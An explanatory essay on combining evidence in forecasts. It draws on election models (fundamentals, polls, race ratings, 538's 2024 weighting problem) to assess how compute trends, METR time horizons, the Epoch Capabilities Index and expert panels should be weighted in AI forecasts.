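# Combining Compute Trends and Expert Judgment in AI Forecasts: What Election Models Can Teach

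## The two forecasting problems and their sources of evidence

Election forecasters and artificial intelligence (AI) forecasters both have to produce one number from several conflicting sources of evidence. Before an American presidential election, a forecaster can look at the economy or at opinion polls. To predict what AI will do in 2030, a forecaster can extrapolate trends in computing power and measured performance, or ask specialists what they expect.

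Suppose that in June a forecast based on the economy has the president's party winning by 3 points, while the polling average has it losing by 1. A forecaster can combine the two numbers into a *blend*, in which each source's share is its *weight* and the weights sum to one. With 0.25 on the economy and 0.75 on the polls, the blend is 0.25 × 3 + 0.75 × (−1) = 0, a tie. With equal weights, the president's party leads by 1 point. The data are the same in both cases, so the results differ only because of the weights.

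Trends and expert judgment can also disagree about AI. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys specialists about AI every month, asked how much white-collar employment would grow by 2030. The median expert expected 2 percent, while extending the existing trend gave 6.8 percent. Averaging the two with equal weights would give 4.4 percent, which might not represent either source well. One alternative is a *mixture*, which draws some scenarios from one source and the rest from the other. With equal weights, half the simulated futures would center on 2 percent and half on 6.8 percent, and the final range would be wider because the sources disagree.

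The gap is larger for the arrival of AI that broadly matches human abilities. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organization RAND, found that models of computing trends have central estimates in the 2030s. The median answer in the latest large expert survey available to them was 2047. Part of the gap comes from wording. The survey question was about machines that outperform humans at every task, whereas the review's definition requires only most economically valuable work. Even with the definition fixed, rephrasing the question can shift the answers by 10 to 15 years. Forecasts from the two sources can be sensibly combined only if they answer the same question.

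### Fundamentals, polls and race ratings

*Fundamentals* are indicators of an election result that do not come from asking voters, such as economic growth, whether the sitting president is running again, and how each state voted last time. To turn them into a prediction, a forecaster fits an equation to past elections. In an invented example, the equation gives the president's party 48 percent of the vote, plus 1 point for each percent of economic growth and 2 points if the president is running again. If the economy grows 2 percent and the president seeks re-election, the predicted share is 52 percent.

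The main weakness of forecasting from fundamentals is the small sample. There were only twenty presidential elections from 1948 through 2024, and there are dozens of plausible economic indicators, so a modeler can nearly always find an equation that fits past results. Presidential approval comes from surveys, so it is not a fundamental under the definition used here, although many modelers treat it as one.

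A poll asks a sample of voters whom they would choose now, so its result varies by chance. With 1,000 respondents in a close race, a candidate's share has a standard error of about 1.6 points, and the margin between two candidates has a standard error about twice that. Averaging many polls reduces this error but does little about errors the polls share, such as those that arise when one party's supporters answer the phone less often.

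Polls predict better as Election Day approaches, mostly because opinion has less time to change. A June poll can measure opinion in June perfectly and still miss the November result by a wide margin. In late July 1988, a Gallup poll had Michael Dukakis 17 points ahead of George H. W. Bush, and Dukakis lost by almost 8. Early on, many respondents are also undecided or have barely thought about the question. Campaigning then informs them about the candidates and brings wavering partisans back to their party. By the last week most of that has happened, and the remaining error is the one polls share, which waiting doesn't remove.

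*Race ratings* are judgments by professional election analysts, on a scale from safe for one party, through "likely," "lean" and "toss-up," to safe for the other. The analysts read the polls and the fundamentals, but they also interview candidates, follow fundraising and hear about private polling. Ratings are most useful in races with few public polls, which include most districts of the House of Representatives. To turn a category into a probability, the modeler looks up how past races in that category turned out. If the favored party won 90 of 100 "lean" races, a "lean" rating gives that party a 90 percent chance of winning.

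### From computing power to capability

*Training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is the closest thing AI has to an economic indicator. For a language model, a common approximation is six times the number of parameters (adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10²³ operations.

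Compute is informative because of *scaling laws*, the measured relation between compute and model error. Error here means how badly the model predicts text that it did not see in training. A simple version is

error = E + A × C^(−α)

where C is compute, E is the error that no amount of compute removes, and A and α are constants that researchers fit to experiments. With α = 0.05, roughly what early measurements on language models gave, ten times the compute multiplies the removable part of the error by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89. That is an 11 percent cut for a tenfold bill, so progress from compute alone depends on compute growing exponentially.

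A *compute trend forecast* predicts AI capabilities from the growth of computing power. The forecaster projects spending and chip performance, usually counts better algorithms as extra compute, and then translates the total into things an AI system can do. The last step is the least reliable, because someone can know a model's prediction error to three decimal places without knowing whether the model can repair a payroll system.

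A *capability trend forecast* extends measured performance over time without modeling the causes. Its advantage is that the forecaster doesn't have to translate compute into ability. But a forecaster who only extends the trend has no way to notice that money, chips or electricity are about to run short, whereas a compute forecaster can include such limits in the model.

### Two measures of capability

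Extrapolating measured performance requires a measure that stays useful for years. Most benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) do not, because models soon answer nearly every question correctly and their scores bunch up at the top. AI forecasters rely heavily on two measures designed to avoid this problem.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, developed the *time horizon*, which is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and that a computer can score them. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and uses the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length. The AI system attempts each task six times. METR then fits a logistic curve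 (S-shaped and always between 0 and 1) to show how the chance of success changes with task length. The 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent.

In symbols, the chance of success on a task of length t is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(k × log₂(t/h)))

where h is the 50 percent horizon and k is the steepness of the curve. Setting t = h gives P = 0.5. Take h = 10 hours and, for illustration, k = 0.6. Success reaches 80 percent when log₂(h/t) = 1.39/0.6 = 2.3, so t is about a fifth of h: the same system has an 80 percent horizon of only 2 hours. Anyone comparing two horizons should check first that the success rates match.

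A 2-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the system works alone. The human times are for somebody new to the project, such as a freelancer on the first day. A system's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length. METR found that GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on roughly a third of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had results that varied from run to run on the rest.

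Time horizons are hardest to measure on long tasks. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, the January 2026 version of the suite had 228 tasks, of which 31 took people 8 hours or more. METR had measured human times for only 5 of those 31, and the rest were estimates. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon was 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729. METR later warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on that suite.

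METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on November 20, 2026. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) reports that the current level is about one human work week for recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and credits the figure to the news outlet The Information. Most of the human times in the new suite are again estimates.

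The estimate of "about a work week" needs a wide margin of error. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis without treating the human times as exact. If those times are all too long or all too short by as much as individual people differ, the horizons change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A 40-hour horizon could then be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours. The *doubling time*, the time the horizon takes to double, changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, because an error that multiplies all the horizons by the same factor doesn't change their growth rate.

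Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that equal multiples of human task time do not correspond to equal increases in difficulty for an AI system. Difficulty barely rises between tasks that take a human 2 minutes and tasks that take 30, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

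The other measure, the *Epoch Capabilities Index*, comes from the research group Epoch AI and combines many benchmarks into one scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. The predicted score is

score = σ(α × (C − D))

where σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent. In the paper's units GPT-4 had a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 at its high setting 2.65. On an imaginary benchmark with difficulty 2.0 and slope 3, the formula gives them 23 and 88 percent.

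Ho and colleagues estimated C, D and α by finding the values that best fit 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models tested on different benchmarks can be compared if other models were tested on both benchmarks. Adding the same amount to every C and D would not change the fit, so the researchers fixed the scale by setting the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to zero.

Giving each model a single number is a simplification. Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than expected from their index values, and worse on one that involves images. Still, the index tracks the logarithm of METR's time horizon closely, with an R² of 0.85 (1 would be a perfect fit). Ho and colleagues' fitted conversion gives GPT-5 a time horizon of about 181 minutes, compared with METR's own estimates of 138 minutes on its original tasks and 214 on the January 2026 suite.

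The public index uses a rescaled version of these units. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* on November 11 that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174. That number means little by itself, but it is useful for comparing models and drawing trend lines. A high score does not show that a model can do a job. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard for employees.

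Ho and colleagues also give a clear example of a capability trend forecast. They extended the best models' past gains of about 0.55 units a year in a straight line, which gave a capability of around 4.4 in October 2028. They call this forecast naive and point out that it ignores whatever drives the trend.

### How an expert panel works

In practice, people adjust trend extrapolations using their own judgment. In January 2026, the longest measured time horizon was about five hours, and the long-run trend implied somewhat under 20 hours by the end of the year. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra suspected that recent growth might be faster, so she raised her median forecast to 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40 hours (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*).

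An *expert panel forecast* pools the numerical predictions of many selected people through a structured survey. The Forecasting Research Institute launched a large panel of this kind, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), in June 2025. Its launch report lists 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. Just over half of the computer scientists are professors, and 20 of the industry group work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. Besides these 339 experts, the panel includes 60 *superforecasters*, people with excellent records in earlier geopolitical forecasting tournaments, and 1,400 members of the public, whose answers the institute reweights to match the US population.

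The panel gets a new set of questions each month, and the institute plans to continue for three years. It wants questions with checkable answers, such as what share of US work hours will involve help from generative AI in 2030, for which the median forecast among experts was 18 percent. Another question asked what share of US electricity will go to training and running AI, and the median was 7 percent. Panelists also explain their reasoning, and they wrote 1.7 million words of explanation in the first three rounds.

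For a quantity like work hours, each expert gives a median forecast, the value that the expert thinks the outcome is equally likely to fall above or below. The panel's headline figure is the median of those medians, so one extreme answer has little effect on it. If five experts answer 8, 12, 18, 25 and 40 percent, the panel median is 18 and the mean is 20.6. If the last expert switches from 40 to 90, the mean rises to 30.6 but the median stays at 18.

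A single median doesn't show how much the experts disagree. The median expert predicted that drugs discovered by AI would account for 25 percent of sales of newly approved US drugs in 2040, but a quarter of the panel said 10 percent or less and a quarter said 50 percent or more. Each expert is also unsure of their own answer. A combined forecast that uses the 25 percent figure should account for both sources of uncertainty.

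For events, panelists give probabilities instead. On average, the experts gave a 23 percent chance to a rapid-progress scenario by 2030, in which AI outcompetes any human software engineer and does years of research in days or weeks. They gave a slow-progress scenario a 28 percent chance.

### Measuring how wrong a forecast is

The weight a source gets in a combined forecast depends on its errors. The *forecast error* is the forecast minus the outcome. *Bias* is the average error, and the *standard deviation* is the typical distance of the errors from that average. The *variance* is the standard deviation squared, and the *precision* is one divided by the variance, so a source whose errors vary less is more precise.

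Here are four invented races, with margins in points for the same party:

| Race | Forecast margin | Actual margin | Error | Forecast chance of winning | Won? | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +6 | +2 | +4 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.01 |
| B | +2 | +1 | +1 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.09 |
| C | +1 | −2 | +3 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.36 |
| D | −3 | −3 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.04 |

The errors average +2, so the forecaster has a bias of 2 points toward this party. The individual errors differ from that average by +2, −1, +1 and −2. The squares of these differences average 2.5, which is the variance, giving a standard deviation of about 1.6 points and a precision of 0.4. The average squared error is 6.5, the sum of the squared bias (4) and the variance (2.5). A forecaster who knew about the bias could subtract it from each forecast, which would remove the 4 but leave the 2.5.

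For quantities that grow by doubling, forecast errors should be measured in doublings. A forecast of 20 hours for a time horizon that turns out to be 40 is one doubling short, and so is a forecast of 2 hours for one that turns out to be 4. Measured in hours, the first error would look ten times as large as the second.

The last column of the table scores the probabilities. The *Brier score* is the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, coded 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Here it is 0.50/4 = 0.125. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always answers 0.5 scores 0.25. Race C accounts for most of the total, though a forecaster who says 60 percent should be wrong four times in ten.

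A forecaster has good *calibration* when stated probabilities match how often the events happen. For example, about 60 percent of the events given a 60 percent chance occur. Four races are too few to establish this. Election modelers can pool hundreds of state and district contests, although forecasts for the same night tend to miss in the same direction and so provide less evidence than the same number of independent forecasts would. AI forecasters have far less evidence. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses, and many of LEAP's questions will not have answers until 2030 or 2040. Past errors can also be a poor guide to future ones after a *regime shift*, a lasting change in the process that produces the outcomes or in how people measure them.

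## Are AI experts like polls?

As an election approaches, forecasters who combine polls with fundamentals usually put more weight on the polls. It is tempting to copy this rule for AI. The argument for doing so has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Compute trends resemble fundamentals, because both are slow-moving causes that a forecaster can measure long before the outcome.
2. Expert surveys resemble polls, because in both cases someone asks people questions and averages the answers.
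3. So a forecaster should weight AI experts the way election models weight polls, starting low and ending high.

The first premise is roughly right, but the second is mostly wrong, and anyone who accepts it will give the most weight to the wrong source.

### Compute and the economy

The economy affects voters with a delay. The political scientists Erikson and Wlezien compared polls with the public's view of the economy over the last 200 days of 15 presidential campaigns, from 1956 to 2012. In April of the election year the two were almost unrelated, but by Election Day voters' choices clearly followed the economy. Throughout the campaign, the part of the polls that tracked economic perceptions predicted the final vote better than the rest did.

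Some forecasters see no use for fundamentals once polls exist. Wang (2014) argued in *Senate Democrats are outperforming expectations* that even an old poll measures opinion more directly than any fundamental does. A reader commented that an economic indicator can only help if voters ignore it when they talk to pollsters and then act on it when they vote. Erikson and Wlezien found something close to that pattern. In late August 2014, Wang's polls-only method had Democrats winning about four of six key Senate races, while news organizations that mixed in fundamentals expected about three. Republicans won all six, so the polls-only forecast missed by more. Because those races moved together, they are weaker evidence than six separate tests.

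Compute has a similar delayed effect. Today's benchmark scores reflect chips that companies have already used, so a forecaster who counts data centers still under construction has information that isn't in those scores.

Compute trends are only partly like the economic data in election models. Economic growth before the next election will probably fall within the range of past election years, whereas a compute trend forecast usually concerns models trained with more compute than any so far. Cause and effect are also harder to separate in AI, because companies buy more chips when their models sell well, while voters' plans to re-elect a president don't make the economy grow.

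### Whom a survey asks

Polls work because the respondents are a sample of the people who decide the outcome. Interviewing every voter leaving the booth would give the election result, apart from small errors caused by voters who lied. Interviewing every AI researcher about 2040 would only show what researchers think will happen, because their opinions don't decide the outcome in the way votes do.

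A bigger sample therefore helps less than it seems to. Suppose experts' dates for some milestone follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 years. With 339 experts, the number on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, the standard error of the median is about

1.25 × 20 / √339 = 1.4 years.

That is how precisely the survey measures expert opinion. The experts as a group could still be wrong by decades.

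Pollsters sometimes ask people who they think will win, which resembles the question in an expert survey. *Forecasting Elections* (Rothschild and Wolfers, 2012) compares the answers with those to the usual question about how people plan to vote, using 345 state-level presidential contests in which the same people answered both. The candidate the majority expected to win did so in 81 percent of contests, while the candidate the majority planned to vote for won in 69 percent. In the 76 contests where these were different candidates, the expected winner won about three times in four.

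Voters' predictions can beat a standard poll, but the reason they do doesn't carry over well to AI surveys. Voters know how they will vote and have some idea how their friends and family will. Rothschild and Wolfers' model implies that respondents answered as if each had polled twenty friends, and the survey combines these small private samples. The method works best when people's social circles differ and when people don't rely too much on information that everyone has. An economist on an AI panel has no such sample of what will happen in 2040, and many panelists probably look at the same benchmark charts.

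Election experts don't have the voters' advantage either. Graefe (2014) studied the last 100 days of seven presidential campaigns, from 1988 to 2012, and found that citizens' expectations were more accurate than expert judgment, ordinary polls, prediction markets and quantitative models.

### Closer counterparts

Expert panels are more like race ratings than polls. The analysts who rate a Senate race generally don't vote in it. They judge it from public evidence and private knowledge, just as AI panelists use benchmark results, compute trends and their own experience. In both cases the private knowledge makes the judgment worth adding, which is one reason the election site FiftyPlusOne includes ratings in its 2026 model.

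Some election experts give numerical forecasts, as AI panelists do. Graefe (2018), in *Predicting elections*, analyzed 452 vote-share forecasts that 36 experts, mostly political scientists, made before the four presidential elections from 2004 to 2016. He compared each with the polling average from the same day. Although 62 percent of the forecasts differed from the polls in the right direction, some overshot the result, and 56 percent of all the forecasts were less accurate than the polls. The average error was 1.6 points for the experts and 1.5 for the polls. The experts didn't beat a simple average of polls even though they had decades of research to draw on and learned the result within months.

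AI's closest equivalent to a poll is a test of a current model. A poll samples voters and a benchmark samples tasks, and both describe the present. Their results also depend on who does the measuring. FiftyPlusOne finds that some pollsters' results consistently favor one party by 1 to 4 points. AI test results can vary far more. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with the standard setup on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which an AI system explores unfamiliar environments without instructions. It scored 99.9 percent with software that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next.

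The best score on a benchmark can only go up, while a candidate's poll numbers can also fall. If a candidate polls at 48 percent today, 48 is a reasonable first guess for next month. A forecaster who starts from a best benchmark score of 48 percent has to add some expected progress, as a capability trend forecast does.

Benchmarks also provide little information about tasks that no AI system can do yet. Erdil (2025) argues in *What AI can currently do is not the story* that extrapolating from past performance works only for tasks that AI already does with some competence. He cites a 2016 table of important AI capabilities by the researcher Andrew Ng, which did not include programming, mathematics, image generation or answering questions. Unlike pollsters, who know which candidates are on the ballot, AI forecasters may not know which capabilities will matter.

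### The case for insiders

One good defense of the original analogy is that some AI experts do help decide the outcome. Researchers at the leading laboratories choose what to train, and they see new models before the public does. They resemble campaign insiders, who help set strategy and read private polls. Some milestones even depend on a company's choices by definition, which makes the company's managers something like the electorate. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes one such milestone, Automated Coder, an AI system so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up using AI for coding.

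But a voter who intends to vote for a candidate can do so, whereas a laboratory that decides to spend a billion dollars on training a model cannot ensure that the model will work. The laboratory's private knowledge also goes out of date. Knowing about an unreleased model may help a lot in predicting the next six months but very little in predicting 2045.

Insiders have interests, too. FiftyPlusOne estimates that polls sponsored by campaigns and partisan groups overstate their own side's support by about 2 points. AI executives raise money partly on their bold expectations for AI. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicting in 2025 that AI would be "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027. No one has a comparable estimate of how much to correct AI executives'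 forecasts.

If employees of AI companies had decisive private information, their forecasts should differ clearly from other people's. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, surveyed such employees alongside economists, AI policy researchers, superforecasters and the public. Differences between the groups were small compared with the disagreement within each group. This is only weak evidence that the employees lack such information, because most of the questions concerned economic growth, jobs and policy, where knowing about an unreleased model may not help much. However, Sarma and colleagues report that people in the same organization, looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about when advanced AI will arrive.

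The sensible compromise is to separate questions about plans from questions about results. When a laboratory's staff say how many chips they will use next year or when they intend to release a model, their answers resemble a poll of voters' intentions. Their estimates of when AI will match human abilities are more like race ratings, which are analysts' judgments of how an election will turn out.

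### Dates and certified results

Election forecasters know how much more accurate polls become as the vote approaches. *The Timeline of Elections* (2015), a research summary from the *American Journal of Political Science*, covers more than 26,000 polls from 312 election cycles in 45 countries. With 200 days to go, predictions of a party's or candidate's vote share based on the polls were typically off by about 6 points in presidential elections and 4 in parliamentary ones. By Election Day, the errors for the two types of election were almost equal. Using a similar collection of polls, Jennings, Lewis-Beck and Wlezien estimated that the best compromise between an early forecast and an accurate one usually comes two to three months before the vote.

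Those findings are only useful to a forecaster who knows how many days are left, and for many AI milestones that is what the forecaster is trying to find out.

Long-range expert forecasts also haven't settled the way polls do. The 2047 median that Sarma and colleagues report comes from a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median in the 2022 survey was 2060, so in one year the expected wait fell from 38 years to 24. The forecast date for full automation of labor moved from 2164 to 2116.

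Elections also end with an official result. Even in 2000, when the presidency came down to a few hundred votes in Florida, the dispute was over in about five weeks. No authority certifies the arrival of *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), the usual name for AI with broadly human-level abilities. After the release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought so too. AGI Society points out that neither statement included a definition or a test. Information Age reported the disagreement under the title *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026).

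Election modelers can also learn from past errors because elections recur, whereas AGI will arrive at most once, and no one will be able to score forecasts of its arrival until they are no longer needed.

### A hard case: the arrival of AGI

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel for AGI forecasts that someone could eventually score. Panelists gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists, and the year they expected this to happen, assuming that it does (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026).

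The definition required AGI to be a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labor. But a footnote in the same article describes a different standard, a system that beats *top* human performance on the vast majority of non-physical tasks.

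The median expert gave an 80 percent chance of AGI by 2100 and, assuming it arrives, a median year of 2050. Superforecasters said 80 percent and 2047. Combining the experts' two medians gives a 40 percent chance of AGI by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5), not an even chance. The overall probability reaches 50 percent when the conditional probability reaches 62.5 percent (0.5/0.8). Experts put the conditional 75 percent point at 2065, so a straight line between 2050 and 2065 puts the overall 50 percent point at about 2057. Leaving out the words "assuming it arrives" therefore makes the forecast about seven years too early.

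The panel's vote causes a further problem. The 23 percent figure for rapid AI progress by 2030 came from an earlier question to the same panel, which the pseudonymous writer titotal examined in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. That question asked what percentage of panelists would choose "rapid" as the best description in 2030, so the figure is a predicted share of votes, though it looks like the probability of rapid progress. The institute corrected its report after titotal's criticism.

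A majority vote also differs from the event it is supposed to settle. In titotal's example, a forecaster thinks rapid progress has a 23 percent chance. If it happens, the panel will recognize it 90 percent of the time, and if it doesn't, the panel will still declare it 20 percent of the time. The chance of a "rapid" verdict is then

0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2 = 0.36.

The institute has a reasonable defense, since it cannot measure anyone's accuracy without an answer it can score. But the election equivalent would be asking analysts to predict whom analysts will later declare the winner.

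Poll weighting doesn't work here because AGI has no scheduled date to count back from and no earlier arrivals from which to estimate the error. Current benchmarks don't help much either, because AGI by this definition includes work that AI systems may not yet do at all. A forecaster can still use the panel's answer, but will have to use judgment to decide how much weight to give it.

### An easy case: a benchmark score in twelve months

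Around the start of 2025, an online survey collected predictions from 421 people about the state of AI at the end of the year. Most reported some experience in AI, though the organizers had not selected them as experts. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with what happened. The starting scores below include those of o3, an OpenAI model whose results came out around the time of the survey.

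| Benchmark | Type of task | Starting score | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Machine learning research | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software repairs | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Using a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

On the four benchmarks scored in percent, the median forecast missed by about 10 points on average. A forecast of no change from the starting scores would have missed by about 30. The current score was useful as a "poll" only after forecasters added a year of expected progress to it.

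The largest forecasting error supports the case for consulting insiders. Many respondents expected companies to avoid publishing high Cybench scores, since proof of hacking ability would attract scrutiny. Someone who worked at one of those companies might have known that it would publish high scores anyway.

A question like this has a fixed date and an agreed scoring method, so the latest measurement should count for more as the date approaches, as it does in election models. In the institute's 2026 survey, for example, the experts' median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours. On April 20, the longest 80 percent time horizon that METR had measured was 1.5 hours. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Anyone who still expected 3.4 hours was predicting growth of about 10 percent over almost eight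 months, just after the record had doubled. A forecaster should have started again from the new measurement and added the trend.

A forecast needs an accurate starting figure as well as a fixed date. People in the 2025 survey also predicted the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Their median was $16 billion, and the result was $30.4 billion. The survey had given them a starting figure of $4.7 billion, based partly on data from August 2024, but the actual level at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Raising the forecast in proportion gives about $22 billion, so the old data explain only part of the miss. Another question, on whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for persuasion, was never resolved because OpenAI dropped the category.

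The table pairs each election source with the AI source that does the same job.

| Election source | AI counterpart | What carries over | What does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fundamentals | Compute trend forecasts | They can reveal changes that current measurements do not show yet, so they are most useful far from the date. | Past elections cover most plausible rates of economic growth. Compute forecasts go beyond past data. |
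| Polls | Tests of current models | Their weight should rise as a fixed date approaches, with corrections for who ran the test and how. | The best score only rises, so the forecaster must add a trend. Tests reveal little about tasks AI cannot do yet. |
| Race ratings | Expert panels | They add private knowledge and help most where measurements are scarce. | Old ratings have known results. Long-range AI forecasts mostly do not. |
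| Campaign insiders | Staff of leading AI laboratories | They know their own plans and unreleased results, but they have an interest in the outcome. | Partisan polls have a measured bias that forecasters can subtract. Laboratory forecasts do not. |

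## Setting weights from error and time remaining

A forecaster can calculate how much weight to give each source from its usual error and the number of days left. Election modelers do this routinely, and in July 2024 they argued publicly about whether one of them had set the weights incorrectly. The same calculation works for AI forecasts with a fixed date, though forecasters have to guess some of the inputs.

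### Precision weighting

Suppose two sources forecast the same quantity. Neither is biased, and their errors are independent, so knowing one error gives no hint about the other. Call their standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂. If the first source gets weight w and the second gets 1 − w, the variance of the blend's error is

V = w²σ₁² + (1 − w)²σ₂².

The best weight is the one that makes V smallest. Setting the derivative to zero gives 2wσ₁² = 2(1 − w)σ₂², and therefore

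w = σ₂² / (σ₁² + σ₂²) = (1/σ₁²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²).

A source's precision is 1/σ², and its weight is its share of the total precision. This rule is called *precision weighting*. Putting the best w into the first formula gives V = 1 / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²). The blend's precision is the sum of the two sources' precisions, so it errs less on average than either source alone.

If the polls have a standard deviation of 4 points and the fundamentals have one of 8, their precisions are 1/16 and 1/64, so the polls get 80 percent of the weight. The blend's standard deviation is 3.6 points.

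When the errors follow bell curves, Bayes' rule gives the same answer. The fundamentals supply a starting belief, the *prior*, which the polls then update. V depends only on the two standard deviations, so blending two sources that disagree by 20 points produces a forecast that looks just as certain as blending two that agree.

### Pennsylvania on July 21, 2024

The election site 538, then part of ABC News, described a case in which its own model departed from this formula. On July 21, 2024, the day Joe Biden left the presidential race, polls of Pennsylvania had Donald Trump ahead by 3.9 points, while the fundamentals had Biden winning by 1. 538 (2024), in *How 538 is adjusting our election model for Harris versus Trump*, calculated that precision weighting should have put 74 percent on the polls and 26 percent on the fundamentals:

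0.74 × 3.9 + 0.26 × (−1) = 2.6.

That is a Trump lead of 2.6 points, with a standard deviation of 7.7.

Each source's error follows from these figures, because under precision weighting a source's variance equals the blend's variance divided by the source's weight. The polls have a variance of 7.7²/0.74 = 80, or a standard deviation of about 9 points. The fundamentals have a variance of 7.7²/0.26 = 228, or a standard deviation of about 15 points.

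The intervals 538 published don't match these numbers exactly. Its range for the final polling average ran from Trump +18 to Biden +10. A 95 percent interval spans about four standard deviations, so this 28-point range implies a standard deviation of 7, not 9. The difference may be due to error in the final polls themselves. 538 estimates that these polls miss by an average of 3.8 points in a competitive state, and including an error of that size raises the standard deviation to about 8.5. For the fundamentals, 538 gave an interval of "about 30 points." If that means 30 points either way, the standard deviation is 15, as expected. If it means 30 points in total, the standard deviation is under 8, and the polls would get only about 53 percent of the weight.

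The model instead produced Trump +0.3, with a standard deviation of 8.3. A weighted average of 3.9 and −1 equals 0.3 only if the polls get about 27 percent of the weight, so the intended weights were nearly reversed.

538 traced the problem to the correlations between states. The model started from the current polls in every state and simulated random movement up to Election Day, with a slight pull toward the fundamentals. It simulated all states together because a swing in Ohio usually comes with a swing in Pennsylvania. The average correlation between states was about 0.8. The model took the pattern of correlations from the fundamentals model as a fixed table of 168 rows and columns, one for each combination of party and jurisdiction. There was little information about how the polls would move by November, so this table pulled the whole forecast toward the fundamentals. The table may not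 be the full explanation, because the problem remained when 538 tried a simpler version with one national shift per party plus random state errors.

The links between states could even push a forecast outside the range of its inputs. In Wisconsin, the model expected final polls of Trump +2.7 and its fundamentals favored Biden by 0.2, yet it forecast Biden +1.3. A reader of the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog worked out how this could happen, using slightly different numbers. The fundamentals had Biden winning nationally by 3.3 points and running 3.2 points worse in Wisconsin. The polls had him losing nationally by 1.5 but running only 0.9 worse in Wisconsin. If the model took its national figure mostly from the fundamentals (Biden +2.1) and Wisconsin's relative position mostly from the polls (1.2 worse), Biden would win the state by 0.9. That margin is better for Biden than either source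 implies for Wisconsin, even though the two figures used to calculate it each lie between the sources.

The old model had passed 538's tests on past elections. In early June, the polls and the fundamentals were close together, so a wrong weight hardly changed the forecast. The fault became visible only in July, when the two moved apart.

### The August mixture

For the race between Trump and Kamala Harris, 538 ran the two forecasts separately, with 10,000 simulations each, and combined them in a mixture. It would have taken 65 percent of the simulations from the polling forecast 200 days before the election. That share rose to 81 percent at 69 days and 98.5 percent on Election Day. 538's methodology page gives 73 percent at 75 days, a surprisingly large difference for six days, although the exact weights also depended on each day's uncertainty.

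A mixture is wider than a precision-weighted blend of the same inputs. If μ₁ and μ₂ are the two central forecasts, its variance is

wσ₁² + (1 − w)σ₂² + w(1 − w)(μ₁ − μ₂)².

With the July figures for Pennsylvania, this is

0.74 × 80 + 0.26 × 228 + 0.74 × 0.26 × 4.9² = 59 + 59 + 5 = 123,

so the standard deviation is about 11 points instead of 7.7. The center is still Trump +2.6. Most of the extra width comes from the first two terms, because drawing from one source at a time never lets the errors of the two sources cancel. The third term is the disagreement, which is small here.

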